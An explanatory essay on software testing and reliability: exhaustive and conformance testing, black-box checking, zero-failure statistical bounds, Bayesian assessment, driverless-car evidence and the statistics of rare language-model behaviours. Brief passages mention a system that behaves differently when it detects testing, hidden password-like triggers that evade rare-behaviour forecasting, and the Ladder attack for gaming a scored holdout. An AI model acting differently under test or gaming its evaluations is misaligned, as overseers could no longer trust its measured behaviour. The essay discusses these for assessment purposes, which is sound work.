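A keypad lock that opens a door after the right ten digits needs only eleven states, one for each number of correct digits entered so far, from zero to ten. A wrong digit takes it back to the start. A dummy keypad, which never opens anything, needs only one state. Even a tester who knows that a real lock would have just eleven states has to try all $10^{10}$ (ten billion) codes to prove that a keypad is a dummy, because any untried code could be the one that works.

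Trying every code on a ten-digit lock takes about 317 years at one code per second. On a simulated lock that can check a million codes per second, it would take less than three hours, so ten digits give little protection against a computer. A twenty-digit lock has only ten more states, but trying every code at the same speed would take about three million years.

The lock is hard to test because a code with nine correct digits produces the same output as a code with none. If the keypad clicked after each correct digit, the tester could find the code one digit at a time in at most a hundred presses, not counting those needed to re-enter digits already found. Automated search faces the same difficulty when a black box's output gives no hint of a failure before it happens. A password that a programmer has hidden in ordinary software works like the lock, and random testing would almost certainly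 miss it.

Turing had described a related limit in 1950, when answering an argument that people cannot be machines because no complete set of rules governs what they do. He said that failing to find such laws of behaviour doesn't show that there are none. As an example, he described a small program he had written for the Manchester computer, using 1,000 units of storage, which took a sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the output for any untried number.

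Turing suggested a thousand years as a reasonable time for discovering a machine's laws by observation. At two seconds per reply, that allows about 16 billion replies, or one for every 630,000 possible sixteen-figure numbers. Knowing that the program was small would hardly have helped. Even if each of its 1,000 units of storage held only one binary digit, there would be $2^{1000}$ possible contents, a number with 302 digits. The lock has one exceptional input among billions of ordinary ones, whereas Turing's program presumably gave replies with no visible pattern. He didn't publish the program, so the challenge is more an illustration than a proof.

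### What a limit on the number of states makes possible

A finite set of tests can prove that a finite-state machine agrees with its specification on every input sequence, however long, if the tester knows the maximum number of states the machine can have. The tester also needs the specification as a state diagram and a way to reset the machine before each test. A set of tests is $k$-complete if passing it guarantees this agreement for every machine with at most $k$ more states than the specification.

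Vasilevskii in 1973 and Chow in 1978 independently showed how to construct such sets. Their method is now called the W-method, and Kruger, Junges and Rot (2024), in *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning*, write it as

$$T = P \cdot I^{\leq k+1} \cdot W.$$

Each test joins three pieces, one from each part of the formula:

1. $P$, the state cover, contains a route to every state in the specification. For the turnstile it has two routes, which are to do nothing and to insert a coin.
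2. $I^{\leq k+1}$ contains every possible sequence of up to $k+1$ inputs, including the empty one.
3. $W$, the characterisation set, contains sequences whose outputs tell the states apart. One push is enough for the turnstile, because it turns only if it was unlocked.

With $k=0$, and leaving out any test that is the beginning of a longer one, the turnstile needs three tests: push–push, coin–coin–push and coin–push–push. If a machine with at most two states gives the right outputs on all three tests, a total of eight inputs, it is a correct turnstile and will respond correctly to all of the infinitely many possible input sequences.

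The proof fails if the machine has even one more state than assumed. For example, a turnstile might count a second coin and let two people through, although under the specification the second coin should have no effect. This turnstile has three states and passes all three tests. The tests for $k=1$ include coin–coin–push–push, which exposes the fault because the second push succeeds.

For the turnstile, the method gives $3 \times 2^k$ tests when the tester allows for $k$ extra states, so each extra state doubles the number. Ten extra states require 3,072 tests and twenty require about 3.1 million. The number grows faster for machines with more inputs, because the middle parts of the tests have to cover every input sequence. With 200 possible inputs, there are eight million sequences of length three and 1.6 billion of length four.

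Extra states can also accumulate quickly. Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, point out that each additional on/off variable in a program can double the number of states. If a turnstile's software contains five such variables that the specification doesn't mention, it may have 64 states instead of two. Allowing for the extra 62 would take about 14 billion billion tests. Hennie had already noticed in 1964 that the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of extra states. Vasilevskii and Chow showed that, for a fixed number of extra states, the size of the test set grows only polynomially with the size of the specification.

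Vaandrager and Melse also found that the standard methods prove more than previously thought. The tests detect every fault in any machine whose states all lie within $k$ inputs of a state that the state cover reaches. With 200 inputs, more than 40,000 states can lie within two inputs of one state. So a machine can have many extra states and still be testable, provided that none of them is far from the states that the cover reaches. The combination lock has only a few states, but one of them is ten inputs from the start.

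This assumption about depth can exclude machines that a limit on the number of states would allow, so it is not simply a weaker version of that limit. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026), which extends the W-method to a wider class of machines, gives an example in which it excludes some machines with four states or fewer. The tester has to get either assumption from somewhere other than the outputs, because Moore's impostor can always have one more state, or a deeper one. A builder who knows how much memory the device contains can supply a limit on the number of states, but it is usually too large to be useful, since one kilobyte of memory allows $2^{8192}$ states.

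### Learning a model and testing it together

Black-box checking gives up on proving that the machine is correct and concentrates on finding violations quickly. Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis proposed it in 1999. It needs only a list of requirements, such as "the server never sends a response before a request", and no complete state diagram. The software builds a diagram of its own as it goes:

1. A learning algorithm sends input sequences to the system and constructs a hypothesis, which is a state diagram that fits the outputs so far.
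2. A model checker, a program that examines all the behaviour a diagram allows, looks for any sequence on which the hypothesis would break a requirement.
3. If there is one, the software tries that sequence on the real system. Either the system breaks the requirement too, and the tester has found a bug, or the hypothesis was wrong and the learner corrects it.
4. If the hypothesis meets all the requirements, the software sends the system more test sequences to look for differences from the hypothesis. It gives any difference to the learner and the loop continues. If no difference turns up, it stops and reports that it found no evidence of a violation.

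The method can't report a false violation, even if its hypothesis is wrong almost everywhere, because the software checks each suspected violation on the real system. One confirmed violation refutes the claim that the system meets its requirements. If the loop ends without finding one, the evidence for that claim is only as strong as the last round of tests.

In most applications, people have run the model checker only once, on the final hypothesis. *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection* (Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) measured the benefit of running it on every hypothesis, as the inventors intended. The researchers used 77 models of real systems, including Bluetooth chips, programs for secure network connections, and controllers from ASML, a maker of chip-manufacturing machines. Every requirement was a safety property, meaning that a finite sequence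 of inputs and outputs is enough to show a violation. They repeated each experiment with 50 random seeds.

Where the software could learn the full model, checking every hypothesis exposed violations with an average of 3.4% of the queries needed to learn it. Most of this reduction came from the test sequences in step 4. On the ASML controllers, which were often too large to learn completely, the method found 94% of the violations. For one controller with 3,966 states, hypotheses averaging 29 states were enough to reveal all five requirements it violated.

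Pellen and colleagues also compared black-box checking with model-based testing, which in their study derived its tests from the requirements alone. Black-box checking found all 27 violations in six systems with every seed. Model-based testing found only seven of them with every seed and never found eight, although it was allowed ten tests for every query black-box checking had needed. On average, black-box checking took 260 queries to find a violation, while model-based testing took 1,498 tests.

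The comparison probably makes black-box checking look somewhat better than it is. The researchers limited each model-based test to twice as many steps as the specification had states, which may have been too few to reach some deep bugs. They also simulated all 77 systems from diagrams that earlier researchers had obtained by learning, so if the earlier learner had missed something like a combination lock in the original device, the simulation would lack it too. And in most of the experiments the software stopped once its hypothesis matched the known diagram, which a tester with a real black box couldn't do. These limitations cast little doubt on the main result, that waiting for a complete model before looking for violations is wasteful.

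Complete test sets would not have been a practical alternative for the larger systems. Some had up to 200 inputs, and Pellen and colleagues could run the standard methods only for $k$ up to 2. They suspect that many of the systems have states deeper than that.

### Testing every input

Testing can show that a program has no bugs if it has few enough inputs to try them all. For most programs, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra was right that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

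Take a function whose input is three 8-bit integers and three on/off flags. Each integer has 256 possible values, so the number of cases is

$$256^3 \times 2^3 = 2^{27} = 134{,}217{,}728.$$

A computer with 32 processor cores, each running 320 tests per second, checks 10,240 cases per second and finishes in about 3 hours and 40 minutes. If every output is right, the universal claim is true. The tester doesn't need a theory of how the function works or an argument that the tests are representative.

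The tester can also try every input to the body-mass program if the claim covers few enough of them. If heights come in whole centimetres from 150 to 200 and weights in whole kilograms from 40 to 140, there are $51 \times 101 = 5{,}151$ cases, which a single core at the same speed can test in 16 seconds. Testing them all would expose both the fault between 21 and 25 and a fault that affected only people exactly 1.73 metres tall. If the program accepts heights and weights with any number of decimal places, the tester can't try them all and has to choose which to test.

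Exhaustive testing still needs an oracle to judge whether each output is correct. Since 134 million outputs are too many to check by hand, the oracle has to be a rule or a second program, and any mistake in it becomes a mistake in the proof.

The function must also give the same output whenever it gets the same input. If it keeps memory between calls, the tester has tried every input but not every sequence of inputs, and Moore's impostor is possible again. Restarting the program before each test removes this problem only for users who also restart it each time. A function that makes random choices can pass on an input once and fail on it later, so one pass per input doesn't prove that it will always pass. The tester then has to estimate statistically how often it fails.

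Even for a function with no memory and no randomness, the number of cases soon becomes too large to test. Adding a fourth 8-bit integer to the example extends the run from under four hours to 39 days. If the three integers have 32 bits each, as ordinary integers in Java do, there are $2^{96}$ cases, and the same computer would need about two billion billion years.

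## How many tests does a claim of reliability need?

A tester who can't try all $2^{96}$ inputs to a function can still put an upper limit on how often it fails. If the function passes 3,000 randomly chosen tests, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than about one input in a thousand. The number of possible inputs doesn't affect the calculation.

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ on an input drawn at random from its operational profile. If a tester draws $n$ inputs independently, the probability that the system passes every test is

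$$(1-p)^n.$$

A system that fails once in a hundred inputs has almost no chance of passing 3,000 tests in a row. One that fails once in a thousand has about a 5% chance. To find the highest failure probability that is still compatible with a clean record at the 95% level, the tester sets the expression equal to 0.05 and solves for $p$:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

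If all $n$ tests pass, the upper bound on the probability of failure is about $3/n$ at 95% confidence and $4.6/n$ at 99%. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) says that 4,602 tests without a failure are needed to claim a bound of one in a thousand at 99% confidence. If one test fails and nobody repairs the system, the 95% bound rises to about $4.7/n$.

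This derivation doesn't depend on how the system was built. The same 3,000 passes would give the same bound for TimSort, a trained transformer or one of Hillis's evolved networks. But the system has to stay fixed, and the tester has to choose it before seeing the results, because picking the best of many tested candidates changes the calculation.

The bound is also weaker than a universal claim. If we tried 3,000 random codes on the ten-digit keypad lock, almost certainly none would open it, and it would pass as a dummy that no code opens. The bound would be correct, since fewer than one code in a thousand opens the lock, but a burglar who knew the code could still get in.

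### One failure in a billion hours

For a system that runs continuously, hours of operation take the place of tests. If the system fails at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, it survives $t$ hours with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$, so $t$ hours without a failure give a 95% upper confidence bound on $\lambda$ of about $3/t$.

| Failure rate to be shown | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one copy |
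|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand hours | 3,000 | 4 months |
| One in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years |
| One in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| One in a billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

Regulators have asked for the rate in the last row. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite an American aviation requirement of less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours, although the rule excluded software faults. They don't consider this excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met the requirement would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

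In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a stricter case, a system that may fail with probability $10^{-9}$ during a ten-hour mission, or about once in ten billion hours. With one copy on test, the expected wait for a failure is 1.14 million years. Testing ten thousand copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years, but the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten. These figures understate the testing needed, because an estimate based on one failure is very imprecise.

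Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process them quickly under test. If the requirement is the same but the system gets one input a day, and a tester can run and check one every tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.32 years. At one input a month, it falls to 16 days. They doubted that this would help many real-time systems, since a flight controller handles ten or more inputs every second and slower systems tend to need more time for each input. A reactor's emergency shutdown system, which may go years without a real demand, is closer to the exception.

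### Does repairing the faults speed things up?

When a system fails, developers normally find the fault, repair it and carry on testing. Reliability growth models try to predict the repaired program's failure rate from the lengthening gaps between failures. This uses the evidence more efficiently than starting again after every repair.

Butler and Finelli tested the limits of that efficiency, using data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. They fitted a curve in which each repair divides the failure probability by about four. At ten inputs per second, their ten-hour requirement allows a failure probability of $2.78 \times 10^{-15}$ per input, which the curve reaches after 23 repairs. But the expected wait for the 23rd fault to appear is 340,000 years. Across the six programs,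 the wait for the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years, even on the optimistic assumption that the early trend continues.

Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so each repair makes the next fault harder to find, and fixing that one improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose estimated mean time to failure was 289 units of running time after 40 failures and 1,054 after 130. Total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean at the first point and 70 times at the second. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of execution.

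A repair can also make a system worse, but most growth models assume that repairs succeed or that the bad ones average out over time. This is a serious omission for a safety-critical system, because a bad repair can do unlimited harm, and outputs can show that a repair did no harm only after the system has run for a long time.

### What can one believe after a clean record?

The 95% in the zero-failure bound describes the method. A system worse than the bound would pass all the tests at most 5% of the time. The 95% isn't the probability that this system is better than the bound. To get that probability, an assessor needs a prior, a distribution describing what they believed about the failure rate before the tests. Bayes' theorem then combines the prior with the results.

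Littlewood and Strigini use a family of priors with two adjustable numbers, $a$ and $b$. After $t_0$ hours without failure, the probability that the system will survive another $t$ hours is

$$R(t) = \left(\frac{b+t_0}{b+t_0+t}\right)^{a}.$$

Under one prior used to represent an assessor who starts out ignorant, a system that has run for $t_0$ hours without failing has a probability of $t_0/(t_0+t)$ of running for another $t$ hours without failing. After 1,000 hours without failure, it therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and a one in ten chance of lasting another 9,000. The assessor would need to see a billion hours without failure before giving the system an even chance of lasting a billion more.

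An assessor with a strong prior can claim higher reliability, but most of the support for the claim then comes from the prior, not the tests. If $a = 1$, the median time to failure is $b$ before testing and $b + t_0$ afterwards. Someone who wants a median of a million hours after a 1,000-hour test has to start with a median of 999,000 hours.

A prior that strong is hard to justify, even for a development method with a good record. After $n$ successes in $n$ projects, an assessor who began with no opinion should expect the next to succeed with probability $(n+1)/(n+2)$, so ten successes in ten projects still leave a one in twelve chance that the next will fall short. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining several kinds of evidence helps somewhat, but nowhere near enough to show that a system meets the most extreme requirements.

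Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject almost twenty years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and thought that their message still held. Cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the doubt had moved from the number of tests to whether the test equipment and the oracle could be trusted. Some requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was allowed one failure in a billion demands, compared with one in ten million for the Sizewell B reactor two decades earlier. They also corrected readers who had credited them with a fixed numerical limit on the reliability anyone can demonstrate, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing somebody will pay for.

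Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, regard the record of airliners as evidence against the pessimists. Aviation authorities certify software by checking how it was developed, without requiring a measured failure rate. Daniels and Tudor say that in nearly 30 years under the standard they discuss, no airliner in passenger service had been lost because such software failed to do what its requirements stated. This is good evidence that careful development can achieve greater reliability than testing can demonstrate in advance. It doesn't refute Littlewood and Strigini, who had said that people would learn of such a success only after a great deal of use. The record also doesn't cover wrong requirements. According to Daniels and Tudor, the software in the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents did what its requirements specified, so an oracle based on those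 requirements would have passed it.

### Conservative Bayesian methods

Few experts can honestly draw a whole probability distribution for a failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference can need only a single statement, such as "I am 99% sure that this system fails on at most one demand in 2,000". Of all the priors that fit the statement, it uses the one that gives the most pessimistic prediction.

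With the statement above and no tests, the worst case puts 99% of the belief at exactly one failure in 2,000 and the other 1% on a system that always fails. Bishop and colleagues show that the probability of failure on the next demand is then

$$0.99 \times 0.0005 + 0.01 \times 1 = 0.010495,$$

or about one in 95. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% of doubt. But a system that always fails can't survive even one test, so the doubt soon shrinks. After only 50 clean demands the worst-case figure is 0.000573, close to the expert's original one in 2,000.

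More clean demands then bring almost no benefit, because the expert has never said that the failure probability might be lower than one in 2,000. Bishop and colleagues avoid this limit by letting the expert also state a probability that the system has no faults at all. Even if this probability is small, enough clean demands will bring the worst-case figure close to zero. They think an expert can defend "this is simple enough that they may have got it completely right" more easily than a precise opinion about tiny failure rates. That seems plausible for a short shutdown program, and much less so for a large neural network. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends the approach to the probability that a system will operate without failure in future.

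The Sizewell B reactor shows why it helps to state doubt explicitly. Its designers originally required the software in the main protection system to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. Experts couldn't agree that the evidence was strong enough. A review of the whole plant found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the simpler backup system could support a stronger reliability claim, and the regulators accepted that. Extensive testing after the reactor was licensed supported the weaker figure. Bishop and colleagues point out that nobody had said how confident the regulators were, or how confident they needed to be.

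### When use differs from the tests

All these calculations assume that the test inputs follow the operational profile. Suppose that one input in 10,000 belongs to an unusual class, and that the system fails on every input in that class. A run of 3,000 random tests has a 74% chance of including none of them. The bound of one in a thousand is still correct, since the true rate is one in 10,000. But if the class makes up a tenth of the inputs in a new setting, the same system will fail a thousand times as often there.

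Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, therefore insist that the distribution of inputs in future use must be identical, not just similar, to the one in the records. They give the example of software with a hidden maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. The vendor's records contain no such combination, because maintenance isn't normal use. If the new owner's equipment occasionally produces it, the software will stop doing its job, even though the two sets of inputs are the same in every other respect.

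Tests don't have to match use exactly to support a modest claim. If no set of inputs is more than $d$ more probable in use than in the tests, the failure probability in use is at most $d$ higher than in the tests, so a tester can add $d$ to the bound. A mismatch of one in 10,000 barely affects a claimed failure probability of one in a thousand, but it makes a claim of one in a billion worthless. Nobody knows a real operational profile to the nine decimal places that the second claim would need.

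Testers may also not know all of a system's inputs. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a program whose developers assured the assessors that it did not depend on satellite positioning signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. A system that reacts to signs of being tested raises a similar problem, because those signs are inputs that will be absent when the system is in normal use.

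### Tests that fail together

A chatbot tester might write 30 requests and reword each of them 100 times. If the chatbot handles either every version of a request or none, the 3,000 tests contain only 30 independent results, and the bound is about 10% instead of 0.1%. Real tests usually fall between this case and full independence. Salako (2022) points out in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that an assessor can't be certain that tests are independent, and derives conservative bounds that show how much this doubt matters.

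Memory inside the system has a similar effect. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program with a counter that overflows on its 65,536th run, much like the one in the Boeing 787, so the program's chance of failing is not constant. They also imagine a program that cannot handle 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run perfectly for 35,040 hours, through the end of 28 February 2020, and failed the next day. They conclude that treating software runs as independent trials with a fixed chance of failure is usually unwarranted.

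Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replied that these examples break the model's conditions, and Littlewood and Strigini (2022) also published a critical response, *Letter to the Editor*. Ladkin is right about the mathematics. One unbroken run is a single trial, however many hours it lasts, and four years without a leap day are not a random sample of dates. Ladkin and Littlewood had already said that either the system must start each trial from a known state or a whole run from start to reset must count as one trial.

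Daniels and Tudor have the stronger practical argument, since engineers do put large numbers of operating hours into the formula without checking these conditions. Choosing the dates at random wouldn't have completely solved the problem, because 3,000 of them would still have about a 13% chance of missing 29 February.

### Failures that nobody notices

If the oracle notices each failure with probability $s$, then $n$ apparently clean tests give a bound of about $3/(sn)$. An oracle that misses half of all failures doubles the bound. This bound is too low if the oracle always misses a particular kind of failure, because no amount of testing will reveal it.

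Records can also lose information about failures that people noticed. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor in a driverless car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. In the paper's example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two false alarms and two missed dangers. A coarser log might record only that there were four failures, which could mean four false alarms or four missed dangers. The paper shows that an assessor who tries to use such a log cautiously can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

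Interpreting even the detailed log requires judgment. When the monitor brakes and nothing bad happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been pointless. The assessor has to work out what the car and the other road users would have done if the monitor had not braked, usually by simulation.

### What survives when a part is replaced?

The zero-failure bound applies to the version the tester ran. Daniels and Tudor say that any change restarts the count unless someone can justify keeping the old data. Whether someone can justify this depends on how the parts of the system fit together.

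Take a customer-service system that sends 80% of requests to hand-written rules and 20% to a neural network. It passes 3,000 random tests, of which 2,400 go to the rules and 600 to the network. The company then replaces the network. If requests still go to the same places and the two parts share nothing, the 2,400 passes remain valid evidence about the rules. The new network needs 600 fresh random tests of its own. If $p_r$ and $p_w$ are the failure probabilities of the rules and the new network on the requests that each receives, the chance of passing all 3,000 is

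$$(1-p_r)^{2400}(1-p_w)^{600} \approx e^{-3000(0.8p_r + 0.2p_w)}.$$

The bracket in the exponent is the failure probability of the whole system, so the original bound of one in a thousand applies again.

Now suppose that the network rewrites every request before the rules are applied. Replacing the network changes the inputs to the rules, perhaps in ways that their designers never considered, so the old system's passed tests no longer support any particular reliability figure for the new combination. The tester can reuse the old test inputs, if customers still ask for the same things, and any correct answers already worked out, but still has to run the new system on those inputs.

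When a system is replaced, people often want to argue that the new one is at least as good as the old, so the old one's record should count as evidence. Rules for medical devices in America and railways in France contain versions of this idea. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) worked out what this argument supports in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*. In one case, an assessor is 99% sure that the old system failed on at most one demand in a thousand, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. After the new system passes ten tests without a failure, its worst-case probability of failing on the next demand is about one in 195. After 1,000 such tests, it is about one in 960. It never falls below one in a thousand, because the assessor hasn't expressed any belief that the old system was better than that.

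Littlewood and colleagues show that using the old system's distribution as the prior for the new one is optimistic, even if the new one is certainly no worse. The replacement might have turned a hopeless system into a mediocre one, which is more likely to pass the tests. In one of their examples, the worst-case estimate after 100,000 tests without a failure is 26 failures per million demands, while reusing the old distribution would give about 9.

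### Driverless cars

Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the zero-failure bound to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a tester who wants 95% confidence that a driverless car does no worse needs

$$\frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million}$$

miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years. Less serious crashes happen far more often, so a fleet can produce useful evidence about them much sooner.

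*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports that by 2020 Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. Twenty million miles without a death would give an upper bound on the death rate of 15 per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate. The simulated mileage is more than large enough in principle, but it supports a claim about real roads only if the simulator reproduces the situations in which the cars would fail. Developers also update the software while the road miles accumulate, so the total covers several versions of the system.

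Companies therefore put cars on the road before anyone can show that they are as safe as required. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) discusses confidence bootstrapping, a proposal by Bishop and others to make this more orderly. The operator starts with limited use and makes claims only about the near future. Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an assessor with no prior knowledge shows why short-term claims are easier to support. A million miles without a failure gives only even odds of surviving the next million, but a 99% chance of surviving the next 10,000. Each safe period then supports a claim about a somewhat longer one. Passengers and other road users still bear the early risk, so whether it is acceptable is partly a political question.

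### Estimating failures that are too rare to wait for

Testers can get more from each test by making failures more common and correcting for it afterwards. In importance sampling, the tester draws inputs from a distribution $Q$ that favours dangerous situations, instead of from the operational profile $D$. Each failure then counts in proportion to how common its input is in real use:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F(x_i)\,\frac{D(x_i)}{Q(x_i)},$$

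where $F(x_i)$ is 1 if the system failed on input $x_i$ and 0 if it didn't.

Suppose a driverless car fails only when the sun is low, the road is wet and a pedestrian steps out, and each of these happens independently on one drive in a hundred. The car fails on one drive in a million, so 800 ordinary drives would almost certainly reveal no failures. If a simulator makes each condition happen half the time, the car will fail on about 100 of 800 drives. Weighting each failure by $(0.01/0.5)^3 = 0.000008$ corrects for how much more often the simulator produces the three conditions together, and gives an estimated failure rate of about one in a million.

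The tester has to know which conditions matter and how common they are. If the car also fails in a situation that the simulator does not make more common, 800 drives will probably miss it, and the estimate will be too low without any sign of the error.

The problem is larger for language models. If a model has 100 million conversations a day, something it does once in ten million conversations happens about ten times a day, and a tester would need about 30 million conversations without seeing it to rule out a higher rate. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reviews recent work on such behaviour. Some studies search for rare inputs that lead to bad outputs. Others deal with the model's own randomness, since it can answer the same prompt well a thousand times and badly once. A third group uses the model's internal activity to guide the estimate, which a black-box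 tester can't do.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses that randomness. Every prompt has some probability of eliciting the unwanted behaviour, even if the behaviour does not appear in the test. Anyone who can see the probabilities the model assigns to each token can calculate this probability for a specific output without waiting for the output to occur. The method uses the highest probabilities in a manageable sample of prompts to forecast the highest probabilities in a much larger one. Wu and Hilton (2024) had forecast only the probability of a particular one-token output on artificial prompts.

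This is extrapolation, like the reliability growth models, and it works only if the dangerous prompts form a continuous tail. Mildly risky prompts in the sample can then indicate how common the very risky ones are. Extrapolation would miss a secret password that triggers the behaviour, since every other prompt could have a near-zero probability of producing it.

*PosteriorBench* (2026) addresses the related task of producing realistic examples of a rare behaviour, such as profanity or switching languages, so that developers can study it. The benchmark scores each method on how much computation it needs, how often it produces the behaviour, and how well its examples match the range of those the original model would produce. No earlier training method beat a simple baseline that samples from the model until it has enough examples and then trains a copy of the model on them. But the baseline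 has to find its first examples by ordinary sampling, which becomes impractical as the behaviour gets rarer.

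## What changes when the test also chooses the system?

The zero-failure bound holds for a system the tester picked before seeing any results. But developers often run many candidates on the same tests and keep the one that does best, and its good result is partly luck.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidates, each of which fails on 2% of inputs, and runs them all on the same 300 random tests. Any one candidate has a chance of $0.98^{300}$, or about 0.23%, of passing everything. If the candidates fail on unrelated inputs, the chance that at least one of them gets a clean record is

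$$1-\left(1-0.98^{300}\right)^{1000}\approx 0.90.$$

If a system were picked in advance, 300 passes would support the claim, at 95% confidence, that it fails less than 1% of the time. Every candidate on this list fails at least 1% of the time, but the developer still has a 90% chance of finding one whose results seem to support the claim.

Selection inflates scores below 100% in the same way. If 100 candidates would each get 80% of all possible questions right, the best score on a 400-question test will be about 85%. Real candidates often resemble one another and fail on many of the same inputs, so their scores differ less by chance and the best score is less inflated, but a tester can rarely say how much less.

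### Correcting for the number of candidates

The correction is simple if the developer fixes a list of $N$ candidates before testing. A candidate with a failure rate above $\varepsilon$ passes $n$ random tests with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is at most $\exp(-\varepsilon n)$. The chance that any such candidate passes can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, so it is at most $N\exp(-\varepsilon n)$, even if the candidates fail on the same inputs. To keep this below $\delta$, the developer needs

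$$n \ge \frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

With 1,000 candidates, a 1% failure rate and 95% confidence, that comes to $(6.91+3.00)/0.01$, or about 991 tests. The original 300 tests support a bound of only 3.3%, which is compatible with the true rate of 2%. The required number of tests rises slowly with the number of candidates, and a million candidates would need about 1,680.

An outsider usually doesn't know $N$. A seller who offers a system with 300 passes may have thrown away 999 others, and the buyer couldn't tell from the system's outputs. The buyer can avoid this problem by testing the system on fresh random inputs. The system is fixed by then, so the calculation for a single system applies. If the system passes on all 300 fresh inputs, the 1% bound holds again, however many candidates the developer tried and however the system was built.

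The lucky winner in the example has only a 0.23% chance of passing another 300 tests. The held-out test also adds few runs, because only the winner needs it. Running 1,000 candidates on 300 tests and the winner on 300 more takes 300,300 runs, while running all 1,000 on 991 tests takes 991,000.

A held-out test works only once. If the winner fails and the developer tries the runner-up on the same tests, the developer is now using the held-out test to choose the system as well. After the developer has tried ten candidates in turn, a clean record on 300 tests can only support an upper bound of 1.8% on the failure rate. A held-out test that uses the same scoring also has the same flaws, so it won't expose a candidate that exploits one.

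### When results steer the next candidate

Developers seldom work from a fixed list. They look at the results, change the system and test it again, and the number of systems they try then understates how widely they have searched. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on machine-learning competitions that shows how large the difference can be. The entrant has to answer yes-or-no questions and doesn't need to know anything about them:

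1. Submit 500 sets of random answers and note the score of each.
2. Throw away every set that scored below half.
3. For each question, give the answer that most of the remaining sets give, and submit the result.

If 4,000 questions count towards the score, the last entry gets about 58% of them right, but 50% of any other questions. Each surviving set is, by luck, slightly better than chance on these questions, and the vote adds up these advantages. If the entrant had written down 501 sets of answers in advance, the chance of any of them scoring above 53.4% would have been at most 5%.

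The last entry depends on which of the 500 sets survived, so it could have been any of up to $2^{500}$ different entries. A correction has to allow for all of these, although the entrant submitted only one.

Sometimes a tester can count everything that a search could have produced. Hillis's best sorting network added 29 steps to the 32 he had given every network. If each of the 29 could compare any of the 120 pairs of places, there are about $2 \times 10^{60}$ possible networks. By the formula, a tester needs about 14,200 random lists to conclude that a network that sorts them all has a failure rate below 1%. This holds however the search used the test results along the way. The same method is impractical for a neural network with a million 16-bit weights, because it would require about 1.1 billion tests.

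### Releasing less information

Another approach is to limit what each result reveals. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a reusable held-out set, guarded by an algorithm called Thresholdout. The developer can see the training data but not the held-out data. When the developer asks for a system's average score, the algorithm computes it on both:

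- If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, which includes some random noise, it returns the training average. The developer learns only that the held-out average is close to it.
- If they differ by more, it returns the held-out average with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise limits how much any single held-out item can influence the answers, a property called differential privacy. The developer can therefore learn how well a system does in general but very little about the quirks of these items. If the held-out set is large enough, then with high probability every answer given before the budget runs out is within a chosen tolerance of the true average. The required size grows with the logarithm of the number of questions and roughly with the square root of the budget, so the developer can ask a very large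 number of questions as long as they seldom overfit.

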